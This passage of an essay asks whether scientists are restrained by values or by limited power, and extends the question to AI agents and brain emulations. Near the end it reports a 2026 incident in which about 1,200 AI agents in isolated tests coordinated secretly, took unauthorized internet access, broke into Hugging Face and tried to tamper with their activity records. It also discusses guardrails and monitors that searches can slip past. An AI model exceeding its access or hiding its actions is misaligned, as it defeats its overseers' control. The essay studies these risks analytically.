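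Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s help to explain the German and Japanese cases. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 people followed instructions to the end, giving what they thought were severe electric shocks. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did so, so the approval of whoever was in the room seems to have mattered a great deal. Jerry Burger repeated part of the procedure in 2009, stopping early for ethical reasons, and found that 70% were ready to go past the point where the victim first demanded to be let out, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version.

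Parking tickets provide a better test of fear. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines because they had legal immunity. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that Kuwait's diplomats averaged 246 unpaid tickets each per year, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. When the city gained the power to take away diplomats' special number plates, violations fell by about 98%. The threat of punishment therefore restrained many diplomats, but others had obeyed the rule when nobody could enforce it. But parking illegally is a minor offence, and the Scandinavians may have worried about their reputations at home.

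Another experiment distinguishes wanting approval from generosity. Jason Dana and colleagues let people divide $10 with a stranger, then offered them $9 to leave before the stranger learned there had been anything to divide. About a third took the $9, although they could have kept all $10 by giving nothing. Almost nobody took it when the stranger would never have known about the game anyway. Those who left gave up a dollar to avoid the stranger's disappointment rather than to help him, which is the kind of motive Byrnes describes. That motive depended heavily on what the stranger would find out.

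### Which explanations survive

The explanation that people don't reflect enough to be ruthless fits the cases worst. Many Chicago scientists became more cautious when they had time to think, and Rudolph clearly understood what forced labour could do for his missile. The cases can't rule out that minds far more reflective than ours would be ruthless, which is what Yudkowsky has in mind when he describes people as having only fragments of consequentialism.

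Fear of punishment clearly restrains some people, but it cannot explain Rotblat or the law-abiding diplomats, and in Germany it pushed people toward doing harm. Lack of power explains much more of the restraint than a hopeful view of science would suggest. When governments gave engineers and doctors control over prisoners, enough of them abused it to run large programmes. Those governments selected their staff and encouraged the abuse, so these cases don't show that most scientists would do the same.

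Researchers' values also help explain why they held back, though in most of these cases those values depended on the people around them. Wanting their colleagues' approval restrained researchers when those colleagues would have objected to harm, and it probably helped Ishii's staff to continue when their colleagues did not object. Carlsmith argues that an agent's dislike of a method is one of the things that keeps it from going rogue, and these cases suggest that this dislike can weaken when respected colleagues accept the method.

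Power can also change whose approval a person receives. Byrnes notes that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, partly because flattery is pleasant and partly because subordinates want to please them. A scientist who could choose all her colleagues might therefore lose much of this restraint without any change in her character. Rotblat kept to his decision without support from the people around him, but he was one of a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos.

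## Whether the need for experiments pushes researchers to acquire resources

Few scientists want power over other people, but nearly all of them need laboratories, instruments, materials and staff that other people control. A researcher who doesn't want power could still end up seeking a great deal of it if she needs experiments to answer her question and equipment to do them.

### What thought alone cannot settle

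Barnett and Gillen point out that an agent doing new science can't start with all the facts it needs, because nobody has discovered some of them. If someone has measured a physical constant, the agent can look it up. Otherwise it has to plan and carry out a measurement. The scarcest resource may change during the project, from money to energy to other people's labour.

Better thinking reduces the number of experiments, but only to a point. Suppose a biologist has 1,024 equally likely explanations for a disease, and each experiment takes a week and gives a yes-or-no result. Testing the explanations one at a time would take her about 512 weeks on average, but if she can design experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations, she will need only 10. A far cleverer biologist with the same starting knowledge would also need 10, because each result supplies at most 1 bit of information.

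To finish sooner, she needs more equipment. With ten laboratories she could plan all ten experiments in advance, run them at the same time and have her answer in a week.

### When building equipment pays

Suppose a job would take W weeks at the present rate, and that spending k weeks on building equipment would make the work m times faster. Building pays when:

k + W ÷ m < W, which is the same as k < W × (1 − 1/m)

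If equipment takes 10 weeks to build and triples the speed of work, a 100-week job drops to about 43 weeks, including the time to build it. A 5-week job would take nearly 12 weeks, so it is faster to start without the equipment. The break-even point is a 15-week job.

Both jobs are finite, but a researcher who wanted only to finish the longer one would still have a reason to gather resources first. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. How much she should gather depends on the size of the job. Suppose she can repeat the process, tripling her speed again with each additional 10 weeks.

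| Rounds of building | Weeks to finish a 100-week job | Weeks to finish a 10,000-week job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 43 | 3,343 |
| 2 | 31 | 1,131 |
| 3 | 34 | 400 |
| 6 | 60 | 74 |
| 7 | 70 | 75 |

For the 100-week job, she should stop after two rounds, when she works 9 times as fast as at the start. For the 10,000-week job, she should stop after six, when she works 729 times as fast. A researcher content to finish the 100-week job in 43 weeks would stop after one round. A goal with a definite end limits how many resources are useful, but if the goal is hard enough, that limit may be far more than anyone would want the researcher to have.

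### Lawrence's cyclotrons

Real equipment rarely keeps improving without costing more. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, invented the cyclotron, which uses a magnet to bend charged particles into a spiral and an alternating voltage to push them each time they cross a gap. In January 1932 a cyclotron with a chamber 11 inches across accelerated protons to 1.22 million electron volts (MeV), according to Berkeley Lab's *A Cyclotron's Long Journey Home* (2013). Lawrence wanted a bigger machine because higher energies let physicists break up more kinds of nuclei.

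Ernest Lawrence was very good at getting what he needed. In 1931 the university's president gave him an empty building with a concrete floor strong enough to hold an 80-ton magnet that a telegraph company had donated. He also asked the local power company for free electricity, with less success. By 1939 he had a 60-inch cyclotron and a Nobel Prize, and he proposed a 184-inch machine that would reach 100 MeV.

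The Rockefeller Foundation agreed in the spring of 1940 to pay for most of the 184-inch cyclotron. Berkeley Lab's *75 Years of World-Class Science* gives the sum as $1.4 million, while Time's *Dollars for Atoms* reported $1.15 million at the time. Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron* says that grants totalling $1,225,000 allowed work to begin that August. The new magnet would weigh 4,500 tons, about 20 times as much as the previous one, and the machine would reach about five times the energy.

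Physics limited Lawrence's cyclotrons more than money did. As a proton approaches the speed of light, it behaves as if it were heavier and takes longer to complete each lap. The effect is about 2% at 20 MeV and 11% at 100 MeV, enough for the proton to fall out of step with the voltage. Strengthening the magnetic field toward the edge corrects the timing but spreads the beam. Lawrence planned to use a million volts or more so that the particles would need fewer laps. If each lap added 2 MeV, a proton would reach 100 MeV in 50 laps. The historians John Heilbron and Robert Seidel, quoted by Berkeley Lab, described this as a plan to get the beam to its target before the spreading mattered.

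Lawrence never had to try the enormous voltage. During the war, his laboratory used the giant magnet to develop a way of separating uranium. In 1945 his colleague Edwin McMillan worked out, as Vladimir Veksler had in the Soviet Union, that gradually lowering the frequency of the voltage would keep the particles in step. The 184-inch machine started up in 1946 using this method and passed 100 MeV. The method made some of the equipment unnecessary, but the machine still needed its 4,500-ton magnet.

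Lawrence's goal had no natural end, since each machine led to questions that he could only answer with a larger one. His career shows that curiosity can lead a researcher to seek steadily more resources. But he was an exceptional fundraiser, and many theoretical physicists of his time needed little more than paper and a salary.

### Reading the data or choosing the experiment

A scientist can avoid the pressure to acquire resources for an experiment if somebody else has already done it. In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could do science this way. Ngo contrasted the sights and sounds an AI would receive through a body it controlled with results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. He thought it plausible that people could train an AI scientist on data more like the collider's.

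Yudkowsky agreed that this would remove something important. An AI that analysed data from a collider it had neither built nor run would not have to plan experiments, which he called "a structural step down" from ordinary science. It would still have to form hypotheses about the real world, and he thought this made its work more dangerous than mathematics. He also warned that training might accidentally produce an AI that actively does science, if that were a simple way of doing the task well.

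Ngo replied that causal influence comes in degrees, and that good science requires much less of it than running a company does. He suggested that an AI might have only a shallow grasp of how to affect the world. They roughly agreed that one could check this by giving the AI a problem slightly unlike those in its training and seeing whether it failed.

The equipment example supports both Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo is right that the amount matters, because nobody has a reason to build equipment for a 5-week job. But an agent that can work this out for a 5-week job can apply the same reasoning to a 10,000-week one, which is why Yudkowsky cared more about an agent's abilities than about how much influence its work required.

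Existing data also can't settle every question. Suppose people who take a certain vitamin live longer, either because the vitamin helps or because healthier people take it. If both explanations predict the same medical records, more records won't help anyone choose between them, but a trial that gives the vitamin to people at random could. Even the collider's data reflect physicists' earlier choices about how much energy to use and which collisions to record. An AI that only reads data therefore depends on people to run experiments and choose what to record.

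### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a far more ambitious system of this kind, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose it gives two theories probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the chance that a drug damages the liver is 0.1 under the first theory and 0.6 under the second. Its answer would be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25.

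The developers would train the system to explain what it observes, rather than to imitate or please people. They would choose a training objective that did not depend on what happened in the world after the system answered. They could also ask it about an imagined world in which it did not exist. This is meant to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, such as an election prediction that changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make the system safer, because it would bring the system closer to the only best solution to its training problem.

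They also argue that probabilities are enough to design experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if the first theory is true and 0.1 if the second is. For experiment B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The expected information from A is:

1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

The same sum for B gives about 0.03 bits. A person could get the four probabilities from the system, do the calculation and choose A, without the system pursuing any goal.

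One objection is that this only moves the planning elsewhere. If someone uses a computer to find the most informative of a million possible experiments, that search is an optimizer, and its top choice might be dangerous or need enormous resources. Bengio and colleagues propose using the system as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm and blocks actions that are too risky. But a wide search will tend to find the plans whose risks the guardrail has underestimated, for the same reason that the design with the highest estimated performance among many tends to perform worse than estimated.

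Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks to Ngo contain another objection, though they predate the proposal. He said that every AI output affects the world, whether or not the AI's makers describe its work as solving intellectual problems. A person who follows a brilliant answer may cause as much harm as a machine that acts on it.

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people would turn AI systems designed as tools into agents, because agents that can choose what to investigate next learn faster. Barnett and Gillen think that an AI would learn much less efficiently if people directed its learning. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies may build agents anyway, which is one reason they want a guardrail.

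Waiting for people to run the experiments would also slow the work. If experiments take up 40% of a project's time, even instant thinking makes the project only 2.5 times faster. The 30-fold speed-up that Barnett and Gillen have in mind would require experiments to take up no more than about 3% of the original time. An agent would face the same limit unless it could also speed up the experiments, which would require more equipment.

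### Whether AI research is short of computing power

AI research is a good place to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, because its experiments mostly run on computer chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

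Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. The inputs can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, adding more of one soon stops helping unless the other increases too. Suppose thinking and computing matter equally, research output is now 1, and the amount of computing stays fixed.

| Amount of thinking (now = 1) | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
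|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 2.0 |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of extra thinking can more than double the output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that computing and labor can replace each other. But experiments may need to be nearly as large as the biggest models, which kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments instead of the amount of computing, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra thinking is useless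 without extra experiments.

The estimates use only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for the same company and year imply a ratio of nine to one. A constant error would have little effect on the results, but they could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

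Other evidence suggests that researchers can do much with little computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. Checking that an idea works at full scale takes much more computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that it takes a long time to learn whether a change has really improved a model.

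In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much computing good judgement can save. Each AI system they tested chose experiments for eight AI research tasks, while a separate AI system wrote the code and ran them, with up to 40 hours on one H100. They compared each system with the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 experts. The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the experts with 2.3 times less computing, so it could match a 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The tasks gave quick feedback, which makes them easier than much real research.

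This saving has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the systems' final scores have improved no faster than before. Better judgement seems to help the systems reach the same results sooner more than it helps them reach much better ones.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to speed up by itself, with no added people or chips, each extra point on an index combining many tests of AI ability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with an AI system that scored 16 points higher than one from early 2025, when the benefit of using AI was unclear. That is about 9% a point (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their speedup, but also that the gain per point is rising.

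In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found that progress sped up by itself in 49% of simulations, but his model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on computing "mixed". They say the limited data would rule out an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody knows whether they do. Training a large model can also take three months or more, and extra thinking does not directly shorten that time.

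A shortage of computing would give AI systems the strongest reason to acquire more, though it is often presented as a reason to worry less because it would slow them down. In the table above, suppose thinking has grown to 100. If σ is 0.5, computing holds the research back, and doubling it would nearly double the output, while doubling the thinking would add less than 1%. If σ is 2, doubling the computing would add only 8%.

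### Asking for resources and taking them

When Lawrence wanted more equipment, he asked the Rockefeller Foundation for money. The foundation knew what the money was for and could have refused, as the power company did. Companies that want more computing power face similar checks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Groves had more authority when he claimed materials for the atomic bomb, but he still needed an official's signature.

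In the equipment formula, a grant and a theft can differ only in how long they take. Suppose a scientist with a 5-week job could apply for a machine that triples her speed, but it would take 10 weeks to arrive. She would finish sooner without it. If she could break into another laboratory and start using its machine after a week, she would finish in less than 3 weeks. Like the chemist who could steal the credit for a discovery, she would gain by cheating, so a rule against stealing matters even when the job is small.

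Chan and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. If so, they took access they hadn't been given in order to learn something, as a scientist might by using equipment without the owner's permission.

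Having to ask for resources restrains researchers only if the person who can refuse is able to judge the request. In 1940 a 100 MeV cyclotron seemed to break the laws of physics, but Lawrence's confidence persuaded Warren Weaver, the Rockefeller Foundation's director of natural sciences, to fund it. The gamble paid off because of an idea that neither man had at the time. An AI much more persuasive than Lawrence might never need to steal resources, because it could get them by asking.

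## Whether a sped-up or copied scientist would stay restrained

The Rockefeller Foundation could take its time over Lawrence's request, because he thought no faster than its officials did and there was only one of him. If engineers could scan the brain of a careful, honest scientist and run it as software, the emulated scientist would begin with the original's memories, habits and scruples, but her owners could run her much faster than a living brain or make a thousand copies. She should still do little harm if scientists are restrained by their values, but she might do a great deal if they are restrained by their limited power.

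Nobody can build an emulation today. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a technical roadmap whose estimates suggest that one might be feasible by mid-century.

### Running fifty times faster

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. A brain emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

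Yudkowsky explored the idea in a 2008 short story. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second, and an unusually clever human race tries to read it. After about six weeks the signal stops, and the next part arrives ten years later. People work out the physics of the senders' universe, and then the senders' psychology. They pretend to be stupid, persuade the senders to connect them to a computer network, and trick someone there into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the senders, a ratio of about 60 billion to one.

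In Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message", humans stand for an AI to show how little data a very capable mind would need. They have ordinary human motives, yet they deceive the senders and never ask permission. Yudkowsky chose that plot, so it isn't evidence, but the humans' plan seems natural until the reader notices that they represent the AI.

A speed-up of 50 times is tiny by comparison, but it would already make rules a greater burden. Suppose a project takes 50 weeks of thinking and one week of waiting for an ethics committee. An ordinary scientist who skipped the committee would finish about 2% sooner. The emulated scientist would do the thinking in one week, so skipping the committee would halve her time. The week's wait would also feel to her like nearly a year.

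Better thinking could not remove delays like this one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an essay in which Anthropic said that even AI systems that improve themselves could not learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting, or hold elections sooner than a constitution allows.

The emulated scientist would also live through 50 years in each calendar year, or 500 years in a decade. Her values might drift over that time, as people's values do, and nobody has ever observed a human mind develop for that long.

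### A thousand copies of one person

A thousand copies of a scientist, each running at 50 times human speed, would do 50,000 researcher-years of work in a year. Suppose a scientist has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of committing a grave breach, such as secretly making a dangerous virus. At that rate, the copies would commit five breaches a year on average. How much the actual number might differ from that average depends on where the risk comes from.

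| Source of the 1 in 10,000 risk | Average breaches in a year | Chance of no breach |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck that strikes each copy independently | 5 | 0.7% |
| A fixed disposition: one scientist in 10,000 would commit a breach every year, and the rest never would | 5 | 99.99% |

In the second case the owners would almost certainly have copied someone safe. If they had not, all the copies would be dangerous and would commit 50,000 breaches.

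Science already has many researchers, and at the same rate, a million of them would commit 100 grave breaches a year. Those scientists differ from each other and work for many employers, so one person's lapse is weak evidence of how the others will behave. An argument that persuaded one copy of a scientist to break a rule, however, would probably persuade the other copies.

Copying also lets testers examine a scientist's character far more thoroughly than any employer can. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the software. If a scientist committed a breach on average once in 10,000 years, she would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 years without one (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A thousand fast copies could complete that test in about seven months. But it would cover only situations the testers had thought of, and a copy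 who suspected a test might behave better than usual.

### Copies that work for the group

Shulman argues that emulations would come under pressure to form "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. One reason is that such groups could be more productive. A company could save a copy of a worker at her most alert, run it for an hour on a short task, delete it and start again from the saved version. Shulman thinks this could increase output several-fold, but only if the copies did not mind being deleted.

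Some people might not mind being deleted if other copies of them remained. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death, knowing that other copies would carry on their work.

Frequent replacement would also keep the copies' values from drifting apart. Shulman points out that a government could therefore staff an army or police force with billions of copies who agreed with each other, and use it to enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Two governments that distrusted each other could send joint teams of copies to inspect each other's weapons, and reset the inspectors regularly so that they could not carry secrets home.

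His most disturbing example is a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its lost members, so it would regard the deaths as little worse than routine deletion.

Copies would also make poor checks on each other. If 1% of people are corrupt, the five-member committee described earlier has a corrupt majority about once in 100,000 cases. Five copies of one person would all be corrupt in one case in 100, about a thousand times as often.

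The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that families and small teams share values closely while nations share them only loosely, and he took this as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Groups can also coordinate through property, contracts and trade, as human societies do. Copies could agree before their creation on what resources they would start with and when their lives would end. Hanson expected copies of one trained worker to cooperate a little better than strangers, but saw no particular reason for this to extend to much larger groups. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulations along these lines.

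Hanson also noted that resetting every copy to the same saved version would greatly reduce innovation, because copies that adapt to different tasks learn things that nobody could easily merge into one mind. This matters for hard tasks in Barnett and Gillen's sense, where researchers keep learning as they meet new obstacles. Resetting the copies every day would keep their values stable but lose much of what they discovered. If the owner let them learn for years instead, the science would be better, but the thousand copies would no longer be quite the person the testers had approved.

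### Working without equals or company

Most scientists work among people who can find their mistakes, but ordinary colleagues could not keep up with the copies. If checking ten hours of research takes one hour, reviewing the copies' yearly output would occupy 5,000 people full time. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company's essay also describes hypothetical firms where 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, so each person would be answerable for the work of 100 to 1,000.

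Copies could review each other's work at their own speed, but they would tend to overlook the same things. If a scientist misses 10% of the errors in a paper, two copies with identical blind spots would also miss 10%, while two unrelated reviewers with the same miss rate would together miss about 1%.

A fast emulation would also be lonely. If a friend outside took ten seconds to answer her question, the wait would feel to her like more than eight minutes. She would probably talk mostly to other copies. If Byrnes is right that the wish for approval restrains people, it would restrain her less, because she would be seeking approval from copies who already agreed with her.

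Well-designed isolation could make an emulated scientist safer. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has suggested that an emulated person might be safer than an ordinary one if she lived in a familiar, supportive virtual world with other people. Nobody outside could manipulate her there, and she would not face situations her values had not prepared her for. He proposed this as a standard of judgement for an AI to learn from, and other researchers pointed out that such a person might behave differently once she realised she was in a simulation. An owner who wanted her to cure diseases would also have to expose her to some of the world's problems.

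### Which copies would multiply

Owners would be selective about whom they copied. In his book, Hanson expects most emulations to descend from a few hundred highly productive people. Eminent scientists are, on average, more ambitious, dominant and hostile than others, so selecting for output might also select for those traits.

After that, competition would determine which emulations were copied most. Shulman expects owners in an unregulated market to keep making copies until an emulation's wages barely cover the cost of its hardware. Even a small advantage would then let one lineage of copies outbid the others. Suppose one lineage in a thousand skips safety checks and so grows 10% more than the rest in each round of copying. After about 73 rounds it would make up half of all emulations, which would take less than three years if a round takes two weeks. Owners would also be under pressure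 to adopt any software change that raised output, even one that might drive the copies insane or alter their values. So a population copied entirely from decent people could become ruthless without any individual deciding to be.

A government could forbid this, but its country might fall behind others that allowed it. Shulman advises selecting and testing the first emulations for benevolence, in the hope that they could set the rules. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon also considers using emulations to help build safe AI, but calls emulation "not a stable resting point".

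### Whether human values work in strange situations

Dai also doubts that good values would be enough, even if nothing selected against them. Machine-learning systems that do well on familiar examples often fail on unfamiliar ones, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their values in a narrow range of situations, so someone who gained great power very quickly might find that those values no longer applied or led to essentially random judgments. Dai once thought of human failings as something like software bugs that appear in rare cases, but he came to think that people may behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations and badly in a great many others.

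One of his examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never means to run it again, or if identical creatures are alive in another copy of the game? Few people have firm intuitions about these questions, but an emulated scientist would face them about herself every time someone deleted one of her copies.

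One reader told Dai that gut feelings are a safety check because they make people recoil when a grand theory calls for mass killing. Dai replied that gut feelings also developed in familiar surroundings, but later suggested that gut feeling and deliberate reasoning can check each other. Another reader argued that people can notice when they are in unfamiliar territory and think carefully, and that careful thinking has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that this protects people from each other much of the time. He doubted it would hold up against a much stronger search for persuasive but wrong arguments, and mentioned cults and Nazism as cases where people were persuaded without such a search.

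A thousand fast copies could carry out such a search on themselves. In 50,000 researcher-years, some copy would probably think of a clever argument that an important rule did not apply to her work, and the others would find it about as convincing as she did. Dai's case rests on an analogy with machine learning, and no experiment has tested it. But the staff of Unit 731 show that people's scruples can fail in new surroundings even without such an argument.

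### Whether a decent person stays decent

The obvious reply is that copying a scientist does not change her. If she would refuse to poison a rival today, she would still refuse tomorrow, even if she were sped up, and so would her copies. She would also have human sympathies, which an AI might lack.

This is a good reply if her refusals come from a strong dislike of the act. In the earlier illustration of Carlsmith's account, an agent with a weaker dislike went rogue once success was almost certain, and one with a stronger dislike did not. Speeding up or copying a scientist would raise her chance of success without changing how much she dislikes the act. She would therefore stay restrained if her dislike was strong enough, but not if she had held back only because the odds were poor.

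In another essay, Carlsmith asks which part of the argument about misaligned AI fails to apply to people. The argument is that two sets of values can agree in everyday cases and still diverge completely when someone optimizes hard for each, that the first AI minds will be tangles of competing drives, and that no outside fact will correct them if they sort out those drives badly. Human minds seem tangled in the same way.

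Human values can diverge too. People who want to maximize happiness and people who want only to minimize suffering both give to charity, but with total control of the universe, the first group might fill it with bliss and the second might empty it. Even two people who wanted to maximize happiness might disagree about what happiness is. Carlsmith follows this reasoning to an absurd conclusion, where each person can trust only her present self, since reading a book might change her.

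Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than an AI that cared only about paperclips, and would not kill everyone. He suggests that much of the problem comes from imagining any agent as an unopposed dictator. People with different values can live together partly because laws and rivals keep any of them from gaining absolute power, so they never find out what each would do with it. He adds that this is only limited comfort about AI, which might upset the balance, and that some of those who hold power must still care about everyone else.

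A reader of the essay objected that if adding powerful beings with different values always made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, and he doubted that it was. He made an exception for newcomers who formed a natural coalition against everyone else, which a thousand copies of one scientist would be well placed to do.

### Groups of AI agents in 2026

Nobody has copied a scientist, but companies already run AI agents in large numbers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find a few agents acting separately. Instead, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the 1,200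 had joined the attack.

The agents most resembled Shulman's superorganisms in their willingness to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. According to Cotra, progress often depended on an agent taking this risk, and the others often pressured it to agree. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning, "We should obey collective", before it apparently gave in.

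*The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned website that explains the investigators' data, covers 1,206 agents. At least 20 asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried. These counts may be incomplete because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. It was one of the models involved, and the investigators were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

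About 58% of the agents joined the attack, which matches neither row of the earlier table. Agents that run on the same model share most of their dispositions, but each of these agents had its own task and had seen different messages. Copies of a scientist might also make different choices at first.

The agents' behaviour is weak evidence about how such copies would act, because it probably has different causes. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), a sociologist at Tel Aviv University offers three hypotheses about why agents sacrificed themselves. Developers train models to be agreeable, so an agent may give way when others keep pressing it. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of stories of solidarity. And some training rewards a group of agents for reaching a shared goal. The sociologist warns against assuming that the agents felt anything like human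 solidarity.

An emulated scientist would have learned about solidarity from living with other people, and nobody would have rewarded her thousands of times for completing tasks. The agents who gave way lost a chance to pass a test, while a copy who agreed to deletion might believe she was about to die.

The incident bears more directly on the disagreement between Shulman and Hanson. The agents cooperated on a large scale although nobody had set out to unite them, which suggests that AI systems may come to share a purpose more easily than Hanson expected emulations to. He could fairly answer that the group lasted only days and had a simple common aim, whereas an economy would have to hold together for years.
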